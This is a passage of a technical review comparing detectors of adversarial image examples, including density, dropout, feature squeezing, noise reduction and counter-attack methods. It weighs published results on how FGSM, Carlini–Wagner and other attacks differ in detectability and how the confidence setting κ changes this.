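| Source | Network and its accuracy | Carlini–Wagner version | Result for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional, 82.6% | L0 | Lower than the original for 92.4% of images |
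| Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional, 84.6% | L2 | AUROC 91.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-32, 92.9% | L2 | AUROC 95.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | DenseNet, 95.2%, and ResNet, 93.7% | L2, untargeted | AUROC 58.7% and 55.9%, combined with class probability |
| Carlini and Wagner | ResNet, 91.5% | L2, targeted | Higher than the original for 80% of images |

The version of the attack, L0 or L2, does not seem to explain the difference in density's results, because Ma and colleagues used the L2 version on nearly the same kind of network as Feinman and density still worked. Their test set included noisy images, which might have been easier to tell from attacked ones. But even if density separated the noisy images from the attacked ones perfectly, its AUROC against the clean images alone would be at least 82.7%, well above 68%. The detector trained on FGSM scored about the same on Carlini–Wagner,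 which suggests that it was flagging low density, as it would for FGSM, rather than high density.

Targeting doesn't explain the conflict well either. Carlini and Wagner's attacks were all targeted, and Feinman and colleagues also describe the attack in its targeted form. An untargeted attack moves the image to whichever class is easiest to reach, where its activations should look more plausible, so we would expect higher densities from untargeted attacks than from Carlini and Wagner's targeted ones. Lee's untargeted images were indeed hard to detect, but no group ran both kinds of attack on the same network.

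Carlini and Wagner also used a different type of network, a ResNet, while Feinman and Ma used simpler networks. But a ResNet alone does not make density fail, since Pang and colleagues used one of similar accuracy and density had an AUROC of 95.3%. Differences in training could still have led the two ResNets to arrange their activations differently.

A more thorough search for the smallest perturbation might also matter, but neither a long search nor a moderately high κ reproduces Carlini and Wagner's result. They compared each image with the closest adversarial example they found. Pang and colleagues also searched thoroughly, with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. When Pang and colleagues raised κ to 10, which takes images well past the boundary, density's AUROC fell to 75.4%, still above the 68% limit.

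The density formula also lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, the score would rise with distance from the training images, so "higher density" would mean lower density. That would remove the conflict, but the missing sign is probably a misprint, because the detector worked in the expected direction on MNIST, where a reversed score should also have caused trouble.

The bandwidth may also be a cause, since Carlini and Wagner don't state the one they used. Density compares an image with one class before the attack and another class after it. If the original class is widely spread and the target class is compact, the density can rise even though the attacked image is unusual for its new class. How often this happens depends on the bandwidth and on how the network arranges its classes.

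None of the four main explanations (attack version, targeting, network type and quality of optimisation) accounts for the conflict on its own. The results of Feinman, Ma and Pang make it unlikely that Carlini–Wagner images generally have a high density on CIFAR-10. But density also did badly in Lee's results, not just in Carlini and Wagner's.

### The dropout retest

Dropout uncertainty did much better in Carlini and Wagner's tests. They ran each image through the network 30 times, after finding that using more than 20 runs made little difference. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with fewer than 1% false positives, but only 75% of Carlini–Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner images.

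The MNIST result supports the common claim. Carlini and Wagner don't give a CIFAR-10 result for FGSM, so their test doesn't show which attack is harder to detect there. Their test does agree with Feinman's finding that uncertainty rises for 92.9% of Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10. Ma's dropout detector also did better on Carlini–Wagner images from CIFAR-10 (AUROC 91.4%) than on those from MNIST (71.3%).

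## Detectors that test whether a prediction is stable

Dropout uncertainty tests a prediction by switching off parts of the network. Other detectors change the image slightly instead. If the predicted class then changes, the image was probably close to a decision boundary, which is unusual for a clean image but normal for one from a minimum-perturbation attack.

### Why stopping at the boundary is a clue

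In this example, an image's position is its distance from the decision boundary, and noise shifts that position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25. The predicted class changes whenever the noise moves the image across the boundary. The table compares an attacked image 0.01 past the boundary, an attacked image 0.5 past it, and a clean image at a distance of 1.

| Image | Distance from the boundary | Chance that one noisy copy changes class | Chance that at least one of ten does |
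|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, barely across | 0.01 | 48% | 99.9% |
| Attacked, well across | 0.5 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Clean | 1 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A detector that makes ten noisy copies of an image and flags the image if any copy changes class would catch nearly every attack that stops 0.01 from the boundary, but only about a fifth of those that stop at 0.5. Its false-positive rate depends on how close the clean images lie to a boundary, because a clean image at 0.5 is as unstable as an attacked image at the same distance.

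Most clean images should lie further from the decision boundary than adversarial examples do. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attack as Defense* that training lowers the loss on each example over many passes, which tends to leave clean images well inside their class. Most attacks are designed to make a small or invisible change, without making the new prediction stable. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest perturbation that would change the predicted class, for 100 images from each of two datasets.

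| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner images are about 770 times closer to a change of class than clean images. FGSM images are only 1.4 times closer, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues took their networks and attack tools from the studies by Feinman and Ma, in which FGSM was the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10. That may be partly because those FGSM images are nearly as stable as clean ones.

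*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) attacks an adversarial image a second time to recover its original class. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.139, and a second attack with DeepFool needed 0.0032 to change the class back. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged 0.157, and the second attack needed 0.0003. When DeepFool was also the first attack, its perturbations averaged 0.196 and the second attack needed 0.0030, which is close to the 0.0039 that DeepFool's usual 2% overshoot would leave.

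They also added random noise with an L2 size of 0.1, making 25 noisy copies of each attacked image and taking the majority class. This recovered the original class for 78.8% of Carlini–Wagner images and 7.9% of FGSM images. The attacked images' distance from the boundary explains much of this gap. In a CIFAR-10 image, only about 1/55 of the noise's length, or 0.0018, points towards the boundary, which is six times the average distance for Carlini–Wagner images and little more than half the distance for FGSM images.

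If the boundary were flat, noise could return at most half the copies to the original class, so a majority vote should usually fail even for Carlini–Wagner examples. Morimoto and colleagues infer that the boundary curves around these images, with the original class on most sides.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed, simplifies an image and measures how far the classifier's output moves. They simplify in three ways:

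- **Reducing colour depth** rounds each value to one of a few levels. With 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and the rest become 1.
- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. In a 2 × 2 window with values 40, 41, 42 and 250, the two middle values are 41 and 42. The filter takes the larger, so an isolated bright pixel of the kind JSMA creates disappears.
- **Non-local means** averages each small patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image, which cancels random noise and keeps edges.

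If g(x) is the list of class probabilities, the detector's score is

‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. It runs from 0 to 2. For example, if squeezing changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on clean images alone, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%.

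These are the detection rates, in percent, of their best combination on each dataset, counting only attacks that fooled the classifier. The Carlini–Wagner and JSMA attacks target the next class in the list.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | 97.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100 | 100 | 91.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 100 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
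| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 91.1 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| JSMA | 100 | 83.7 | – |
| *False-positive rate* | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

Feature squeezing misses FGSM examples more often than those from any other attack tested on both colour datasets. Each rate comes from only about 50 images, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 21% and 100% is too large to be due to chance. Aldahdooh and colleagues later found the same order on CIFAR-10, with a smaller gap.

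MNIST is the exception because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding to 1 bit removes a change of 0.3 from any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, so it removes a large FGSM perturbation as easily as a small one. In a colour photograph, most values lie between the extremes, so such coarse rounding would destroy the picture.

Xu and colleagues were surprised by the poor results for FGSM and BIM. They suspect the reason is that these attacks make larger perturbations, while feature squeezers are best at removing small ones. Median smoothing restored the correct class for 87% of Carlini–Wagner L2 images on CIFAR-10 but only 38% of FGSM images.

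Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner made larger perturbations than BIM, both in L2 size and in the largest change to any value. Yet feature squeezing caught 98% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 55% of the BIM images. The stopping rule may explain this. BIM keeps lowering the correct class's probability while it runs, whereas the Carlini–Wagner objective doesn't reward extending the wrong class's lead beyond κ.

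With the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, the detector can also miss images at the decision boundary. Such an image might have a probability of 50% for the correct class and 50% for the wrong one. If squeezing undoes the attack perfectly, the probabilities become 100% and 0%, and the score is only 1, which is below the threshold. Xu and colleagues avoided this case by tuning the attacks for high confidence, since a simple confidence check would reject low-confidence examples. DeepFool's images still had an average confidence of only 73%, which may explain some of the DeepFool misses.

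### What the 98.8% and 87.5% figures measure

A separate note, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, reports 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. These figures are easy to mistake for detection rates, but they are accuracies on equal numbers of clean and attacked images:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
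|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 99.3% | 1.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 95.3% | 20.3% | 87.1% |

The headline figure for the CIFAR-10 detector understates how many attacks it catches, but the detector also rejects one clean image in five. The test used a single squeezer, 2 × 2 median smoothing, and pooled the L0, L2 and L∞ versions of Carlini–Wagner. It didn't include FGSM, so we can't tell from it whether Carlini–Wagner is harder to detect than FGSM.

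Xu and colleagues blame the false positives on the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of the clean images and gave unstable predictions for many of them. The attack settings may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues used Carlini's code with mostly default settings, which normally include κ = 0, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a mix of clean and attacked images. That threshold, 0.74, was low enough to catch images on the boundary, but it also flagged many clean ones.

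### Adaptive noise reduction

In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) compare only the predicted class before and after filtering. They therefore need no threshold on the probabilities, and they treat an image on the boundary as suspicious whenever filtering changes its class.

The filter adapts to the image's complexity, measured by the entropy of its grey values. If the entropy is below 4, as in a typical handwritten digit, the filter rounds the values to two levels. Between 4 and 5, it uses four levels. Above 5, it uses six levels and also computes a smoothed version, in which each pixel is the average of 13 pixels in a cross shape. For each pixel, it then keeps whichever of the two results is closer to the original value, to avoid unnecessary blurring.

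Liang and colleagues tested FGSM and DeepFool on the same ImageNet classifier, GoogLeNet. The false-positive rates below follow from their counts of clean images whose predicted class changed.

| Attack on GoogLeNet | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | 89.6% | 9.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 78.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepFool | 94.5% | 6.9% |

The detector caught more of the DeepFool images than of the FGSM images while flagging fewer clean ones, even though Liang and colleagues had chosen the filter's settings using only FGSM images, which should have made FGSM images easier to detect. Doubling ε made FGSM images harder to detect, whereas it makes them easier to detect with a detector that measures noise.

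The detector caught 98.9% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST, with 0.9% false positives, and 100% on ImageNet. These tests used different classifiers from the FGSM tests, so the gap in detection rate between FGSM and Carlini–Wagner is less certain than the gap between FGSM and DeepFool.

### Detection by a second attack

A detector can also attack the image a second time. Unlike filtering, an attack searches directly for the decision boundary, so the detector can use the length of the new perturbation as its score. A very short perturbation suggests that the image has already been attacked.

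*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) shows why this should work for Carlini–Wagner. The attack's size term pulls the image back once it has crossed the boundary, and the paper proves that a successful attack therefore converges to a point on the boundary. A second attack that starts close enough to that point needs almost no perturbation. The length of the second perturbation can therefore be used to tell attacked images from clean ones, and the separation approaches perfect as the first attack runs longer.

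The proof covers the L2 version of the attack on ReLU networks. It requires step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... It also sets κ = 0, so the penalty reaches zero when the two classes tie. Real attacks stop after finitely many steps, so the separation is imperfect, but Rottmann and colleagues still report AUROCs of up to 99.73% in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

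The argument doesn't extend to FGSM, which doesn't pull the image back toward the original. Rottmann and colleagues note that second-attack detectors tend to catch strong attacks, which succeed reliably with very small perturbations, more reliably than weaker ones. In the same paper, they describe Carlini–Wagner attacks as among the most difficult to detect, but these attacks are among the easiest for this kind of detector to catch.

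Zhao and colleagues developed a version called attack as defense, or A²D, which counts the steps the second attack takes. FGSM can't serve as the second attack because it always takes one step. CLEVER scores would measure stability more directly, but computing one took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image. The second attack's running time would also work in principle, but it varies with how busy the computer is.

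Morimoto and colleagues tested A²D again in their 2026 paper, using four different second attacks. One of them, Boundary Attack, needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves along the boundary towards the image under test. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Second attack | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner | False-positive rate |
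|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 81.2 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 13.4 |
| BIM, L2 version | 83.4 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 14.4 |
| JSMA | 84.3 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 100 | 14.3 |
| Boundary Attack | 52.4 | 96.1 | 65.1 | 96.7 | 3.6 |

FGSM is the hardest attack to detect in every row. With Boundary Attack as the second attack, the detector flags the fewest clean images, and it misses almost half the FGSM images but 3% of the Carlini–Wagner images. With the other three second attacks, it catches more FGSM images but flags about one clean image in seven, which would be far too many in most applications.

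The order doesn't hold on every dataset. With BIM as the second attack, A²D caught every FGSM and Carlini–Wagner image on MNIST. On ImageNet, it caught every FGSM image and 97.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images. FGSM's single step may have ended closer to a boundary on those networks. That would fit the MNIST CLEVER scores, which put FGSM images more than 30 times closer to a change of class than clean images.

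### What a higher κ changes

The evidence so far compares different attacks, which differ in more than how far their examples lie past the decision boundary. Raising κ increases that distance within a single attack, but it also makes the perturbation larger.

The extra distance keeps an image misclassified after changes that would otherwise correct the error. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, made Carlini–Wagner images on one network and tested them on another. On MNIST, the second network classified 98.9% of the images correctly when κ was 0 and only 5.2% when κ was 40. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 96.3% to 84.5%.

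Adaptive noise reduction becomes slightly less effective as κ rises. In Liang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the detection rate fell from 98.9% at κ = 0 to 98.4% at κ = 2 and 96.4% at κ = 4, with missed images rising from 11 to 36 out of 995. On ImageNet, the detector caught every image at every κ, but with only about 100 images per setting, a true miss rate of 2% or 3% could easily go unnoticed. A κ of 4 is fairly low, so these tests don't show what happens for examples further from the decision boundary.

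Lu and colleagues tested values of κ up to 40 against the LID detector, which combines neighbour-distance scores from every layer. They used the networks that Ma and colleagues had published and trained a separate detector for each κ.

| κ | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 detection rate | MNIST AUROC | MNIST detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 53.8% |
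| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 78.6% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 77.8% | 31.5% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 81.9% | 48.9% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the decline happens by κ = 20. This may be because an image loses the unusual LID it had on the boundary once it is well inside the wrong class. The remaining AUROC of about 83% must come from some other trace. On MNIST, detection partly recovers at κ = 40, perhaps because the larger perturbation pushes the activations away from those of ordinary digits. Lu and colleagues don't test either explanation, and they report detection rates without false-positive rates.

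Lu and colleagues trained the detector on all five values of κ together, as a defender who doesn't know κ might. On CIFAR-10, detection at κ = 0 fell from 89.2% to 44.6%, and detection at the higher values hardly improved. The detector uses the same layer weights for every image, and most of the attacked training images had a high κ, so the learned weights may no longer have suited images on the boundary.

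The network probably matters too, since κ made almost no difference to LID in Ma and colleagues' tests with batch normalisation. Stopping early also doesn't guarantee detection. Lu and colleagues tested the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini–Wagner that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well as the sum of their squares. At κ = 0 this attack should also stop near the boundary, but with one rule for selecting its result, LID's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 82.2%, compared with 92.3% at κ = 10.

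### The trade-off between size and stability

In a linear example, raising κ makes an attack harder to detect by testing stability but easier to detect by perturbation size. Suppose, as before, that a clean image has a lead of 8 logits and that a perturbation can change this lead by at most 50 logits per unit of L2 size, so the boundary is 0.16 away. An attack with confidence κ needs a perturbation of size (8 + κ)/50 and ends κ/50 past the boundary. The last column uses the earlier illustrative model, in which a detector responds only to perturbation size.

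| κ | L2 size of the perturbation | Distance back to the boundary | AUROC of a detector that measures size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 62% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 88% |

At κ = 0, the perturbation is almost undetectable by size, but a second attack immediately reveals that the image was altered. At κ = 8, the attacked image is exactly as far from the boundary as the clean one, so a stability test can't distinguish them. Above κ = 8, the attacked image is more stable than the clean one, so a detector that flags instability ranks the two in the wrong order. By then the perturbation is at least twice as large as it needed to be. Clean images differ in their lead, so a real detector would get worse gradually instead of failing at a particular κ.

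FGSM with a fixed ε often resembles the bottom rows, even though the attacker doesn't choose a κ. This fits the finding that the wavelet noise estimator detected FGSM almost perfectly and Carlini–Wagner not at all, while A²D detected Carlini–Wagner more easily than FGSM on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who knows about a stability test faces the same tradeoff between evading the test and keeping the changes small. Xu and colleagues tested an attack designed to fool both their MNIST classifier and feature squeezing. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, but many of the resulting images looked obviously altered. When they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3, it succeeded on 1%.
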